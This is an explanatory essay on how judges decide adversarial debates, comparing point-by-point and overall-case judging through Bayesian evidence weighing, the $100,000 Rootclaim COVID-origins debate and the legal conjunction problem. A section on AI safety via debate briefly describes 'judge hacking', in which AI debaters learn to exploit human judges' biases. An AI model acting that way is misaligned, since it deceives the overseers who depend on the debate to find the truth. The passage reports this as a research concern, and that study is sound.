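# Judging evidence by adversarial debate: do judges follow the overall case or the point-by-point exchanges?

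## What a judged debate is, and two ways of deciding one

In a judged debate, two sides argue for opposing answers to a question, and a third party, the judge, decides between them. Criminal trials and school debating tournaments work this way. Since 2018, artificial intelligence researchers have also studied debates between AI systems.

Judged debates vary little in structure from one setting to another. Each has a question with two possible answers, and each side takes one. In American school debating, as the National Speech & Debate Association's *Judging Debate* describes it for new judges, the question is a resolution that one side supports and the other attacks. Over a tournament the same students will probably defend both sides, whatever they believe, and in one format a coin flip settles who takes which. The sides take turns presenting their own case and rebutting the other's, and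 most formats add periods of cross-examination. The judge stays silent and records the arguments in notes that debaters call the "flow". At the end the judge names a winner on a ballot and explains the decision in writing, referring to specific arguments.

Some formats give the judge more to do. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges questioned the debaters, stated after each round how likely each answer seemed, and chose when to end the debate.

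People use debate because the judge usually knows less than the debaters. A judge who hears only one expert can't easily tell a sound argument from one that merely seems sound. A second expert with the opposite interest has both the motive and the knowledge to find the flaw. Michael and colleagues argue that neither side should then get away with a claim that its opponent can convincingly refute. This assumes that the debaters are about equally skilled and that the judge can recognise a good refutation. If one side is better at arguing, the exchanges it wins partly reflect that skill.

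### Two ways to reach a verdict

Suppose a café's till is £200 short one Friday night, and the owner has to decide whether Dana, who closed up, took the money. Two colleagues argue the case, one accusing Dana and the other defending her. The accuser says Dana was alone with the till for an hour, and the defender concedes this. The accuser says Dana was behind with her rent. The defender denies it, but a text message proves the accuser right. Dana had told the owner that she never opened the till after closing, but the till's log shows that she did, and the defender cannot explain this. The defender points out that the till was short by about the same amount on each of the four previous Fridays, and that Dana was on holiday for three of them. The accuser has no answer to that.

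*Line-by-line judging* means deciding a debate by who won each exchange. An owner who judges this way rules against Dana, who lost three of the four exchanges.

*Overall-case judging* means deciding a debate by which side's account best fits all the evidence taken together. Money that goes missing every Friday, with or without Dana, suggests a weekly cause, perhaps a supplier who takes cash that nobody writes down. This account explains all five shortfalls and is consistent with Dana's hour alone and her late rent, since many innocent cashiers close up alone and owe rent. It doesn't explain her false statement about the till. The accuser's account does, but it needs some other explanation for the three Fridays when Dana was away. An owner who judges this way would probably clear her.

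The example makes the overall view look better than it is, and one more fact would reverse that. If the log had also shown Dana entering a fake refund of exactly £200, an owner who already favoured the supplier theory might have explained that away too, while an owner judging each exchange in turn would have had to address it.

Both descriptions are simplified, since few judges merely count exchanges or ignore them altogether. *Choosing a Winner*, guidance that the American debating league NCFCA updated in December 2025, accepts "a range of reasonable methods" for reaching a decision and warns that even experienced judges may disagree in close rounds. The league's *Team Policy Debate Judge Reminders and FAQs* tells judges that a team does not necessarily lose for ignoring a lesser argument if a more important one outweighs it. A judge can therefore take notes on each exchange and still decide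 the debate on one important argument. Judges also mix methods outside tournaments. Both judges of a $100,000 debate on the origin of COVID-19, for example, combined intuitive reasoning with a calculation, as the blog Astral Codex Ten reported.

Legal scholars have a similar pair of terms. Schweizer (2012), in *Comparing Holistic and Atomistic Evaluation of Evidence*, calls an evaluation "atomistic" if it assesses the strength of each item of evidence separately and then combines the results by a fixed procedure, and "holistic" if it forms one coherent picture of the case. Atomistic evaluation resembles line-by-line judging, but it can give some items more weight than others. An atomistic evaluator can give the Friday pattern a hundred times the weight of the late rent, and so clear Dana, while a pure line-by-line judge only counts how many exchanges each side won.

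### Weighing evidence with numbers

The standard way to do that comes from probability theory. It starts from the *prior odds*, which compare the two answers before the judge takes the disputed evidence into account. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), the prior odds that a defendant is guilty are 1 to 1,000. Each piece of evidence then has a *Bayes factor*: how many times more likely that evidence is if one answer is true than if the other is. (The encyclopedia calls this the likelihood ratio and uses "Bayes factor" for a related quantity.) In the example, hair of the defendant's colour at the scene is 40 times more likely if the defendant is guilty, and a DNA match is 200 times more likely. The judge multiplies:

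1/1,000 × 40 × 200 = 8

The odds are now 8 to 1 in favour of guilt, a probability of about 89%. Whoever closes the café is alone with the till, so Dana's hour alone is just as likely if she is innocent as if she is guilty. That evidence has a Bayes factor of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged, so the accuser gained nothing by winning that exchange.

Multiplying in this way is valid only if the pieces of evidence are *independent*, meaning that if you already knew the true answer, learning one piece would not change how likely the other is. At the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins for a robbery in Los Angeles in 1964, an expert witness multiplied the supposed frequencies of six features of the robbers, including a beard (1 in 10) and a moustache (1 in 4), and got a chance of 1 in 12 million that a random couple would have all six. The jury convicted, but the Supreme Court of California reversed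 the conviction in 1968. The features were not independent, since men with beards often have moustaches too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that nobody had obtained the individual frequencies by a reliable method. Similarly, five arguments in a debate that all rest on one doubtful witness are worth closer to one argument than to five.

A judge who has settled on a probability still needs a rule for turning it into a verdict. The *burden of proof* determines which side has to convince the judge, and so which side loses if the judge stays unsure. It comes with a standard for how sure the judge must be. On the probabilistic reading that Ross (2024) discusses, a claimant in a civil case has to show that the claim is more than 50% likely, so a judge who thinks it is 60% likely would find for the claimant. A 60% probability of guilt should not be enough to convict someone of a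 crime. Two judges who agree about the evidence can therefore reach opposite verdicts if they apply different standards.

### Why AI researchers study debate

Developers train AI models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Michael and colleagues point out that when raters cannot, training produces models that sound truthful but may not be.

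*Scalable oversight* is the name for methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) explain in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that such methods are needed because human feedback has to stay accurate even as AI systems reach and then pass expert level on important tasks. Debate is one candidate method. In the original proposal, *AI safety via debate* by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), two AI systems argue before a human judge, whose verdicts are used to train them. AI researchers also use the word "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a problem among themselves and take a majority vote. Those methods have no judge and are meant to get better answers out of the models, whereas judged debate is meant to help somebody weaker than the models decide what to believe.

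To find out whether debate helps, researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser, who may have been told to defend the wrong answer, argues to the judge. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the adviser tries to mislead the judge half the time. Their judge saw two possible answers and questioned one expert adviser, who was assigned the correct answer in half the cases. The adviser could write twice as much per round as a debater, so that the judge had the same amount to read in both formats. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

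However, a judge who always believed such an adviser would be right exactly half the time, and Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes consultancy easy to beat. So they also tested "open" consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend, and a condition in which the judge answers without help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, use only open consultancy as their main comparison. Otherwise, they argue, debate gets credit for beating an adviser forced to defend something it would not endorse. Debate could also beat consultancy with assigned answers and still leave the judge no better off than answering unaided.

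The difference between line-by-line and overall-case judging matters especially when the verdicts are used to train the debaters. Training against a judge who counts exchanges would reward piling up small wins, while training against one who looks for the best overall account would reward a smooth story, true or not. Researchers call it *judge hacking* when a debater wins by exploiting a judge's predictable errors instead of by being right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) write that advanced systems may learn to exploit people's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases.

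### What judges do, and what they should do

Whether judges should follow the exchanges or the overall case depends on what the debate is for, and is a separate question from which they do follow. NCFCA tells its judges to evaluate how well the teams debated each other and to set aside their own beliefs about the topic, so a judge can correctly award the round to the side with the false answer. Courts aim to find the truth but also to protect defendants, which is why there is a burden of proof. *Atomism, Holism, and the Judicial Assessment of Evidence* deals with the earlier decision of whether to admit a piece of evidence. It argues that judges have no simple choice between taking evidence singly and taking it together, partly because the choice also shifts power between judge, attorneys and jury. In scalable oversight, the judge only wants the true answer, so the better way of judging is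 the one that finds it more often, including against debaters who have learned how the judge decides.

Some evidence about how judges behave comes from actual verdicts. A single well-documented debate, like the one on COVID-19, lets researchers examine closely how particular judges got from the exchanges to a decision. Competitive debating offers written rules and a great many ballots. Neither source has an answer key to check the decisions against. Experiments on mock jurors can change one feature of a case and measure how much the verdicts change, which gives much better evidence of what causes a verdict. But if the experimenters invented the crime, there may be no real culprit, and so no way to score the jurors as right or wrong.

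Mathematics can help judges decide how they should judge. If each point is given a weight, it can be used to calculate how far a count of won exchanges may differ from the probabilities, but somebody has to supply the weights. Theoretical work on AI debate covers what a limited judge could learn if both debaters argued as well as possible, which real debaters may not do.

Trials on questions with known answers come closest to joining the two questions, because the experimenters can check the judge's verdict. Carro and colleagues, for instance, asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate, which separates the debate's effect from what the judge already believed. Such a trial shows whether judges ended up right, but it cannot show which way of judging led to their answers unless it also collects their reasons. Many trials use AI models as judges instead of people because models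 can judge thousands of debates. It is doubtful whether the results apply to people, because in the same experiments debate made the human judges more accurate, while in most settings the model judges gained nothing comparable and some got worse.

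## A case report: the $100,000 debate on the origin of COVID-19

The debate began as a bet. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, a project that tries to settle disputed questions by giving each piece of evidence a Bayes factor and multiplying the factors together. He offered to stake $100,000 on Rootclaim's conclusions against anyone willing to debate them in front of judges. One conclusion was that the virus behind COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors first identified it. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student with no debating experience, took the bet. He argued for natural spillover, the view that the virus passed to people from animals, most likely at the city's Huanan seafood market, which also sold live wildlife.

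Rootclaim's *What is the source of COVID-19 (SARS-CoV-2)?* (2020) applies the method, starting from a 78% chance of natural spillover and a 0.7% chance that researchers had developed the virus and released it by accident. It then divides the likelihood of natural spillover by 20 because the outbreak began in Wuhan, home to one of the few laboratories that modify viruses to study how they become more dangerous, and by 8 because the virus has an unusual feature, the furin cleavage site. After eleven such steps, it puts the probability of the lab accident at 89%.

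Wilf and Miller advertised for judges among the readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten and agreed on two. Will van Treuren is a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a Stanford doctorate and a background in bacteriology and immunology. Eric Stansifer is an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. The two contestants paid each judge $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The judges gave separate verdicts, and either could declare a draw.

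Miller thought a fair judge would side with him with 80% probability, so he put the chance of losing both votes at 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, provided the votes were independent. They probably weren't, because both judges would watch the same performance, and Miller most feared performing badly under pressure on the day.

The debate took place over three video sessions, each with presentations from both sides followed by about three hours of questions. The first session covered the early cases. The second covered the virus's genetics, with Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, standing in for Wilf. In the third, the two sides argued about how to combine the evidence. Both judges decided for Miller. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, followed the debate and published a long account of it. He also held the stakes in escrow for a fee of $1,000.

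### The first cases at the market

The first five officially confirmed patients were vendors at the Huanan market, and about half of the first 40 had some link to it. Roughly 1 in 10,000 Wuhan residents worked there as vendors. Miller argued that a virus from wildlife would be expected to surface where people sell wildlife, while a virus from a laboratory could have surfaced anywhere in the city, so the chance that it would surface first among those vendors was 1 in 10,000.

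Wilf answered that some people with no connection to the market had fallen ill earlier. He cited a Mr Chen, the British expatriate Connor Reed, and 92 patients whose records the World Health Organization had selected for review. Miller had a reply for each. Chen had said in an interview that he went into hospital with a dental problem and caught the virus there. The WHO's reviewers had rejected all 92 cases. Reed had told his story to a tabloid months afterwards, and no hospital had reported his supposed positive test. Miller repeatedly won exchanges of this kind.

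Wilf's better argument was that a crowded, badly ventilated market with cold, wet surfaces is a likely place for any virus already in the city to start spreading quickly. When China had nearly eliminated COVID-19, several new outbreaks began at food markets, including a large one at Xinfadi in Beijing, and nobody thinks those came from wildlife. Miller replied that the Xinfadi outbreak came from imported frozen fish. He added that cases at Huanan had doubled about every three and a half days, the same rate as everywhere else, so the market had not sped up the spread.

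This stemmed from a disagreement about what the 1 in 10,000 means. It is the probability of the market cases *if* the virus leaked from a lab. The Bayes factor also depends on how probable those cases were if the virus came from animals. Wilf put that probability below 3%, because in the SARS outbreak of 2002 the virus had mostly reached people through restaurants and other food handlers. He thought the probability under a lab leak could not reasonably be less than 1%. On his figures, the market cases favour natural spillover by a factor of 3 at most. Miller's figure gives a factor of 10,000, but only if a natural outbreak was certain to appear at that market.

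Alexander accepted part of this. He had started with a factor of 10,000 and divided it by four because Huanan accounted for perhaps a quarter of the places in Wuhan where a spillover could have happened. He then divided by five out of respect for Wilf's confidence, which left a factor of 500.

### The furin cleavage site

The virus's spike protein has to split before the virus can enter a human cell. Furin, an enzyme in the human airways, cuts it at a place called the furin cleavage site. By Deigin's count, the virus is the only one of about 1,500 known viruses in its family with such a site. In the genetic code, the site is a block of twelve new letters, while the virus's other differences from a known bat virus are mainly scattered single letters. Two years before the pandemic, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and American partners had applied for money to add such sites to bat viruses.

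Miller pointed out that the funder had rejected the application, that the plan gave the engineering work to the University of North Carolina, and that the Wuhan institute had no known virus close enough to start from. Insertions of this length also happen in nature. He also argued that the site looks like poor engineering, because virologists would have expected it to work badly and a standard design existed that everybody expected to work better. Deigin replied that researchers might have picked an odd site on purpose, to make the virus easy to track or to test different designs.

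Wilf says he could have put the chance that this site evolved naturally at one in a million. He used a factor of about 20 instead (Alexander's account also mentions 30), because one in a million assumes he had made no mistake about how such viruses evolve. Making an estimate less extreme to allow for possible errors in the reasoning behind it is called adjusting for model error.

Miller had not adjusted his 1 in 10,000 in this way. The table uses only these two pieces of evidence to show how much the adjustment matters.

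| Treatment of the two figures | Market cases: factor for natural spillover | Furin site: factor for a lab leak | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller's unadjusted, Wilf's adjusted | 10,000 | 20 | 500 to 1 for natural spillover |
| Both unadjusted | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 to 1 for a lab leak |
| Both adjusted as Wilf would | 3 | 20 | about 7 to 1 for a lab leak |

Wilf believes the judges did something like what the first row shows. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024), he complains that when they could not decide between the sides they ended up with "some average of the two", and that averaging modest and extreme numbers favours whoever supplied the extreme ones. Miller's own analysis used a factor of 50 on the furin question, so to anyone comparing the two tables, Wilf seemed to have already conceded the point.

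The second row is no more reliable than the first, because its figure of a million is based on the assumption that a lab leak was certain to produce this exact site. Wilf found the same mistake in Miller's treatment of the market.

### How far to trust a very large number

Wilf defended his caution with an example from court. A prosecutor says that only one innocent person in a billion would match the DNA from the crime scene. But laboratories mix up samples, police officers occasionally plant evidence, and an innocent person's belongings can end up at the scene. The chance that an innocent suspect matches is therefore at least as high as the chance of one of these events, which is far higher than one in a billion.

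The same reasoning applies to the market. Suppose that Miller's argument about random locations has a 99% chance of being right, and that if it is wrong, a leaked virus had a 1 in 10 chance of surfacing first at the market. The probability of the market cases, given a lab leak, is then

0.99 × 1/10,000 + 0.01 × 1/10 ≈ 1/900

A 1% doubt about the argument cuts the factor from 10,000 to about 900, even if natural spillover was certain to produce the market cases. A 10% doubt would cut it to about 100. The result now depends almost entirely on the guess about how the argument might fail, rather than on the count of vendors.

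Alexander agreed with the principle but thought people could easily take it too far. Someone could list a hundred reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow and, out of humility, give each a 1% chance. The probability of a sunrise would then be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Very strong evidence is also quite common in ordinary life. For example, a lottery winner who has cashed the cheque is right to believe they won, even though the odds were 100 million to one against. Alexander found none of Wilf's specific objections to the 1 in 10,000 figure convincing, so he couldn't tell whether to adjust it to 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. The answer in this debate depended on the size of that adjustment, and there is no formula for calculating it.

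Wilf had another reason to distrust extreme factors. If the market cases really are 10,000-to-1 evidence for natural spillover, and the furin site is 10,000-to-1 evidence for a leak, then a 1-in-10,000 coincidence has happened whichever theory is true. It is more likely that somebody has miscalculated. Alexander thought this was a good argument and lowered some of his own factors as a result.

Miller's most extreme figure, around 1 in 10²⁵, came from a slide that broke the lab-leak theory into about twenty steps, gave each a low probability and multiplied them. Alexander called this an instance of the *multiple-stage fallacy*, a term he takes from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The fallacy is to split a claim into many steps and multiply their probabilities while overlooking that the steps depend on each other and hesitating to call any step nearly certain. For example, perhaps only 1 in 10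 engineers would choose this kind of furin site, and only 1 in 20 would put the extra amino acid in front of it that the virus has. Multiplying these gives 1 in 200, but an engineer who was deliberately trying out odd sites might well do both. If half of those who did the first also did the second, the true figure would be 1 in 20, which is ten times higher. A tenfold error at each of twenty steps would make the product wrong by a factor of 10²⁰.

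The slide turned out to be a parody, and Alexander (2024) apologised in a follow-up post, *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, for not presenting it as one. During the debate, Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to one for a lab leak to show what the calculation gave without any allowance for human error, and Miller had responded with unadjusted odds of his own. Wilf later asked Alexander to print his adjusted odds. Miller had never worked out any adjusted odds and asked for no change. So Alexander's comparison again set one side's adjusted odds beside the other's unadjusted ones, this time making Miller look unreasonable.

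Alexander reproduced a reader's list of the six analysts' totals, which comes to roughly the following odds. (Alexander had regrouped everyone's factors to make them comparable, so Miller's total differs from the one on his slide.)

| Analyst | Part in the debate | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Wilf | Argued for a lab leak | 500 to 1 for a lab leak |
| Alexander | Onlooker | 16 to 1 for natural spillover |
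| Daniel Filan | Onlooker | 25 to 1 for natural spillover |
| Van Treuren | Judge | 300 to 1 for natural spillover |
| Stansifer | Judge | 1,300 to 1 for natural spillover |
| Miller | Argued for natural spillover | 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 for natural spillover |

The estimates span 23 orders of magnitude, mostly because of the parody. The spread among the two judges and two onlookers, who followed the same debate, is more informative. Their odds differ by a factor of about 80, which looks harmless only because all four favour the same theory. If the same spread were centred on even odds, it would run from 9 to 1 for one theory to 9 to 1 for the other.

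Part of the difficulty may be that the two theories are too vague to have definite probabilities. *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, notes that "lab leak" is a composite hypothesis that covers many different stories. A virus that researchers engineered and a wild virus that infected a researcher collecting samples would both count as research accidents, but the furin site is evidence only for the first.

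### What the judges said they did

Wilf thinks he lost because the judges did Bayesian arithmetic badly, and he blames himself for not explaining it better. The arithmetic plays a much smaller part in the judges' written decisions, as Alexander quotes them. Stansifer wrote about 30,000 words on the considerations that had moved him before he presented any calculation. He was "not convinced" that a calculation was an appropriate way to estimate the odds, and did one because it seemed only fair after criticising Rootclaim's at such length. Van Treuren, who wrote about 10,000 words, tried both reasoning intuitively and running the numbers, and was relieved when they gave the same answer. He thought Bayesian methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", and tend to hide the intuition in the choice of evidence and values.

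By their own accounts, neither judge reached his verdict by multiplying numbers. That doesn't fully answer Wilf, because a judge who has heard "1 in 10,000" defended for hours may let the number influence his intuitions without ever putting it in a table. Van Treuren's relief is also weak evidence that he was right, since, as he said himself, someone who already leans one way can easily choose values that lead there.

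Alexander went from about 50% to 90% confident in natural spillover. On Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, a market on who would win the debate opened at about 70% for the lab-leak side and swung towards Miller as the videos came out. Alexander suspects that some of the later movement came from hints in the participants' behaviour. A separate market on where the virus came from moved much less, from about 70% to 60% for a lab leak. Many bettors may have thought Miller was the better debater without thinking he was right, or, as Alexander also suggests, most of them may never have watched the debate.

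### Who had the big picture?

Wilf's main complaint was about how the debate was judged. He argued throughout that getting the overall inference right mattered more than winning nested disputes about single pieces of evidence. In his closing argument, he admitted that Miller probably knew more about the virus's origins than anyone else in the world. Miller had won most of the specific points, but Wilf thought that judges who considered the whole case would still have found a lab leak more likely.

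Alexander granted that this can happen, and made up an example in which two people debate whether aliens visit the Earth. The sceptic says it makes no sense for aliens to come all this way, circle a few fields in Kansas and leave no other trace. The believer produces an honest witness who saw a UFO. The sceptic says the witness may have been drunk. The believer uses phone records to show that the witness is at a mosque on almost every Islamic holy day, and so is a devout Muslim who doesn't drink. The believer has clearly won that exchange, but the sceptic's case never depended on the witness being drunk.

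However, Alexander thought that Wilf had no argument comparable to the sceptic's opening one. Both sides relied on the same sorts of evidence, and Miller's withstood questioning while Wilf's did not. Alexander guessed that Wilf's overall case rested on two facts: the pandemic began in a city with a major coronavirus laboratory, and the virus has the twelve-letter insertion.

Miller lost the exchange on the first of these, which was central to Wilf's case. He pointed to high-security laboratories in other Chinese cities, but those did far less work on coronaviruses. Wilf had calculated from population figures that a natural pandemic would start in Wuhan 1.5% of the time. Miller put the figure at 3%, and later said it could be as high as 10% because the city was a hub of the wildlife trade. Even at 10%, a natural pandemic starting there would be a real coincidence.

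Miller also had an overall case. In the genetics session he retold the lab-leak theory as a single story and listed what it required. The Wuhan institute had to take up the half of a rejected project that was meant for another university, start from a virus that nobody had yet reported finding, and add a site that should not have worked. The resulting virus then had to escape and turn up beside a wildlife stall miles away. A judge who ignored the tally of exchanges and asked only which story fitted better could have voted for Miller because of this argument. However, one viewer, who began at 65% to 80% for a lab leak and finished below 10%, thought the lab-leak side had the convincing big picture but failed on the details.

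In his follow-up post, Alexander turned Wilf's complaint against lab-leak advocates, writing that they were the ones "hyperfocusing on little details". One of their favourite examples was a sewage sample from Brazil that had tested positive in November 2019. Alexander asked why there was no epidemic if the virus had been spreading in Brazil by then, since it would have had time to infect the entire country before doctors recognised the first case there. He compared the lab-leak case to a stamp collection, a set of anomalies with no story to connect them.

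By the time he replied to Alexander in *COVID origins debate*, Wilf (2024) was arguing that the case for natural spillover rests on the market cases alone and that everything else favours a lab leak. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the judges got lost in details, because it makes the whole verdict depend on how much weight one detail gets.

Michael Weissman, a physicist at the University of Illinois, made the same point using Alexander's own numbers. Weissman's *Open Letter to Scott Alexander* goes through Alexander's claims line by line, then turns to the method. Alexander's odds were 17 to 1 for natural spillover, including a net factor of 2,200 from evidence about the market. Without that factor, the remaining evidence favours a lab leak by about 130 to 1. Weissman argues that the 2,200 is reliable only if several things are all true, including that Chinese officials properly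 reported the early cases and that doctors did not look harder for patients who lived near the market. The factor cannot be larger than the odds that all these conditions hold. Weissman argues that nobody could be 2,200-to-1 sure of that, and that even a factor of 100 would tip Alexander's total towards a lab leak. Weissman would put the factor nearer 20, based on market outbreaks elsewhere in Asia.

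That limit is somewhat too strict, because it holds only if a failed condition would make the market cases practically certain under a lab leak. If a leaked virus had only a 1 in 10 chance of surfacing first at the market, a 1% doubt about Miller's argument still leaves a factor of about 900, as calculated above. But the main criticism still holds, because Alexander's total favors a lab leak once the market factor falls below about 130, and doubts of ordinary size can lower it that far.

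Weissman also reports making this kind of mistake in the other direction. The furin site encodes the same amino acid twice in a way that is rare in such viruses. He first put the chance of this happening naturally at about 1 in 1,500, assuming that the site evolved like the rest of the virus. He raised the estimate to about 1 in 50 after taking into account that the site probably arrived as a single insertion.

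Alexander had already admitted that he had not worked through Weissman's full analysis, which ran to 25,000 words and used calculus. Judges in most debates are also unable to work through every analysis in full.

### Changing the format

Wilf wanted two changes for future debates. The first was to argue in writing instead of on video, because Miller's memory and speed had counted for so much. Miller seemed to have slides ready for almost any challenge. The second was to hear from the judges earlier, so that a debater could learn what the judges had misunderstood in time to correct it.

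Rootclaim has since made both part of the standard rules of its challenge. The two sides take turns adding to a shared document, and the judges comment after each turn. The word limit drops by 30% each turn (10,000, then 7,000, then 4,900, and so on) to stop anyone from winning by flooding the document. A live debate follows, in which neither side may introduce new information unless the judges ask for it or both sides agree.

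Debating in writing would give a slower debater time to check a claim like the one about Mr Chen. Early comments from the judges might have exposed the mismatch between adjusted and unadjusted numbers before it did any harm. Such comments would also show both debaters what the judges find persuasive, which helps a debater with a weak case as much as one with a strong case. Alexander liked both changes but doubted they would have changed this result.

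He suggested testing the method instead of debating. Wilf could train five people to use it and see whether they reached similar probabilities on the same question without comparing notes. Wilf replied that this wouldn't convince a wide audience. The test would at least have shown whether the factor of 80 between the judges and onlookers came from the method or from their inexperience with it. However, the five people could also agree because they had learned the same mistakes.

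### What one debate can show

In late 2026 the origin of the virus is still unresolved. Nobody has confirmed an animal source or documented a leak. Experts in a survey cited in the encyclopedia entry *COVID-19 lab leak theory* put natural origin at 77% and a lab leak at 21%. Turley (2026), in *This is Going to Surprise Some People*, reports that Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden White House's COVID-19 response, now calls a lab leak most likely. Weissman (2026), in *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable*, attacks the main study behind the market theory.

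So nobody can check whether the judges' verdict was right. Other people's opinions are a poor substitute for a known answer, and some of them are not independent of the debate. Around the time of the verdict, a group of forecasters with strong records also favored natural spillover, 75% to 25%, but they listed the debate among the ten sources they had found especially interesting.

The debate also cannot show which way of judging produced the verdict. Miller won most of the exchanges, told a coherent story and was by far the better debater, and any of these could have won him both votes. To separate these explanations, someone would have had to rerun the debate with the sides swapped or have a weaker speaker present Miller's arguments. Wilf offered a rematch, but Miller declined.

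A single case can only establish that something is possible. Here two competent judges spent about 100 hours each on a question, and the loser could still make a serious argument that the judges had compared numbers on different scales. The records are detailed enough to show where that could have happened and how much it would have changed the odds. They also show that both sides can tell a judge to "look at the whole case", so a judge who wants to follow that advice still has to decide how much each piece of evidence should count.

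## Why the side that wins most points can still be wrong

Deciding a debate by who won more exchanges could give the wrong answer even if the judge knew exactly how much each piece of evidence should count. That assumption is optimistic, since in the COVID-19 debate the two sides' values for a single piece of evidence ranged from 3 to 10,000.

Take a debate between sides A and B that starts from even odds and covers ten independent points. A wins eight of them, and each is 1.5 times more likely if A is right than if B is. B wins the other two, and each of those is ten times more likely if B is right. Multiplying gives

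A: 1.5⁸ ≈ 26

B: 10² = 100

The odds are about 3.9 to 1 for B, so B has about an 80% chance of being right despite losing by eight points to two. Each of B's points is worth almost six of A's, so A would need twelve points to overtake B's two.

Now suppose that B's two points rest on the same evidence. The first might be a neighbour's account, and the second a newspaper report that relied on the same neighbour. The factor of 10 then counts only once, so A leads by 2.6 to 1 and the probability that B is right falls to about 28%. B won both exchanges fairly, but a judge who took them one at a time could easily miss the overlap.

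Counting points works if they are all independent and equally strong, because the odds then depend only on the winning margin. A side that wins six points to four, with each point favoring its winner by 1.5 to 1, has odds of 1.5², or 2.25 to 1.

How a debater won an exchange also matters. Refuting an opponent's argument usually returns that argument's Bayes factor to 1, which removes a reason to believe the opponent without adding any evidence for the other side. If all eight of A's wins were refutations like this, A would have no evidence, and the probability that B is right would be 99%.

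### Chains, majorities and weights

An *aggregation rule* turns findings on separate points into a verdict on the main question. How the points relate to that question determines which rule is right and how much one refuted point should weaken the case.

Some cases are chains of claims that must all be true. A prosecutor might argue that a man bought poison, went to a party, reached the victim's glass and put the poison in it, and that the poison killed the victim. If each link is 90% likely given the ones before it, the whole chain is 59% likely (0.9⁵). If one link is false, the case fails, however strong the evidence for the other four. Even a rebuttal that only lowers one link from 90% to 50% reduces the total to 33%. Some AI debate protocols are also this sensitive to a single sub-claim.

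A false step always defeats an argument, but the conclusion may still be true. A prosecutor might argue that a man bought poison at a particular shop and used it to murder someone. If the poison didn't kill the victim, the man is not a murderer, but if he didn't buy it at that shop, he may have bought it elsewhere.

Counting points is the right rule when the question itself is about a majority, such as which of two television channels is better on most weekdays. If five points are each independently 90% likely to hold, the chance that at least three hold is 99%. A refuted point changes the verdict only if the count was three to two. Few disputed questions of fact have this form. A judge who doesn't know how strong the points are might still count them as a rough guide, but the debaters decide how many points to raise, and either can split one argument into four.

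For independent pieces of evidence, the right rule is a weighted sum. This is equivalent to multiplying Bayes factors, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. On a base-10 scale, each of A's points weighs 0.18 and each of B's weighs 1, so B leads by 2 to 1.4. Refuting a point removes only that point's weight, unless the refutation also discredits a witness on whom other points rely. B's probability rises from 80% to 85% if A loses one point, but drops to 28% if B loses one.

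Debaters have an incentive to misdescribe how the points in a case fit together. Someone attacking the case will say that it depends on every point, so one refutation defeats it. The person defending it will say that the points are independent evidence and the case can survive losing one. The judge has to settle that disagreement before using the number of points won to decide the debate.

### Winning every point and still probably being wrong

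A side can even win every point and still probably be wrong. In a civil trial, the claimant usually has to prove several *elements*, such as that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Suppose a jury thinks these two elements are independent and each 60% likely. The claimant has proved both by the usual standard of more than 50%, but the probability that both are true is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. With three such elements, it is about 22%.

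A claimant can prove each element of a claim even though the claim as a whole is probably false. Lawyers call this the *conjunction problem*. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made it famous in 1977 and concluded that standard probability theory is the wrong tool for trials. *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* (Schwartz and Sober, 2017) traces the problem to two rules that people assume the law contains. The first is that a claimant who proves each element wins, and the second is that a claimant wins only if the whole claim is more likely than not. If a claim has two independent elements, each 60% likely, it passes the first rule but fails the second, because the whole claim is only 36% likely.

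Schwartz and Sober defend the law professor Dale Nance's 1986 reply that a claimant must prove each element and also show that the whole claim is probable. They found that most American jury instructions fit this reading, although the forms on which some juries answer element by element are less clear. Under this rule, a claimant with four independent elements would have to prove them to an average probability of about 84%. Many people find that unfair. Schwartz and Sober attribute this reaction to an untutored intuition that the elements' probabilities should be averaged. I would not dismiss the complaint so quickly, because how often deserving claimants should lose is partly a policy question.

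The gap is smaller when the points depend on each other. Testimony from a witness who saw the driver run a red light, for example, supports both carelessness and causation. If carelessness is 60% likely, and causation is 90% likely given carelessness, the whole claim is 54% likely and the claimant wins.

Others have tried to defend the element-by-element rule. Charles Nesson imagined a claim with two elements, one 70% likely to be true and the other 60%. The claimant's story, in which both are true, is 42% likely. The three alternatives, in which one or both are false, are 28%, 18% and 12% likely, so the claimant has the most probable single story. But the defendant doesn't have to choose one alternative, because the claim fails if either element is false, and the chance of that is 58%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar proposal by Edward Cheng, which faces much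 the same objection.

Kevin Clermont borrows from fuzzy logic, a mathematics of vague categories, and gives a claim the strength of its weakest element, which is 60% in Nesson's example. Schwartz and Sober reply that this amounts to rounding the other element up to 100%. Line-by-line judging also rounds up every point a debater wins. The judge ignores the margin, so a 1.5-to-1 point counts as much as a 10-to-1 point, and a 60% element counts as much as a certain one.
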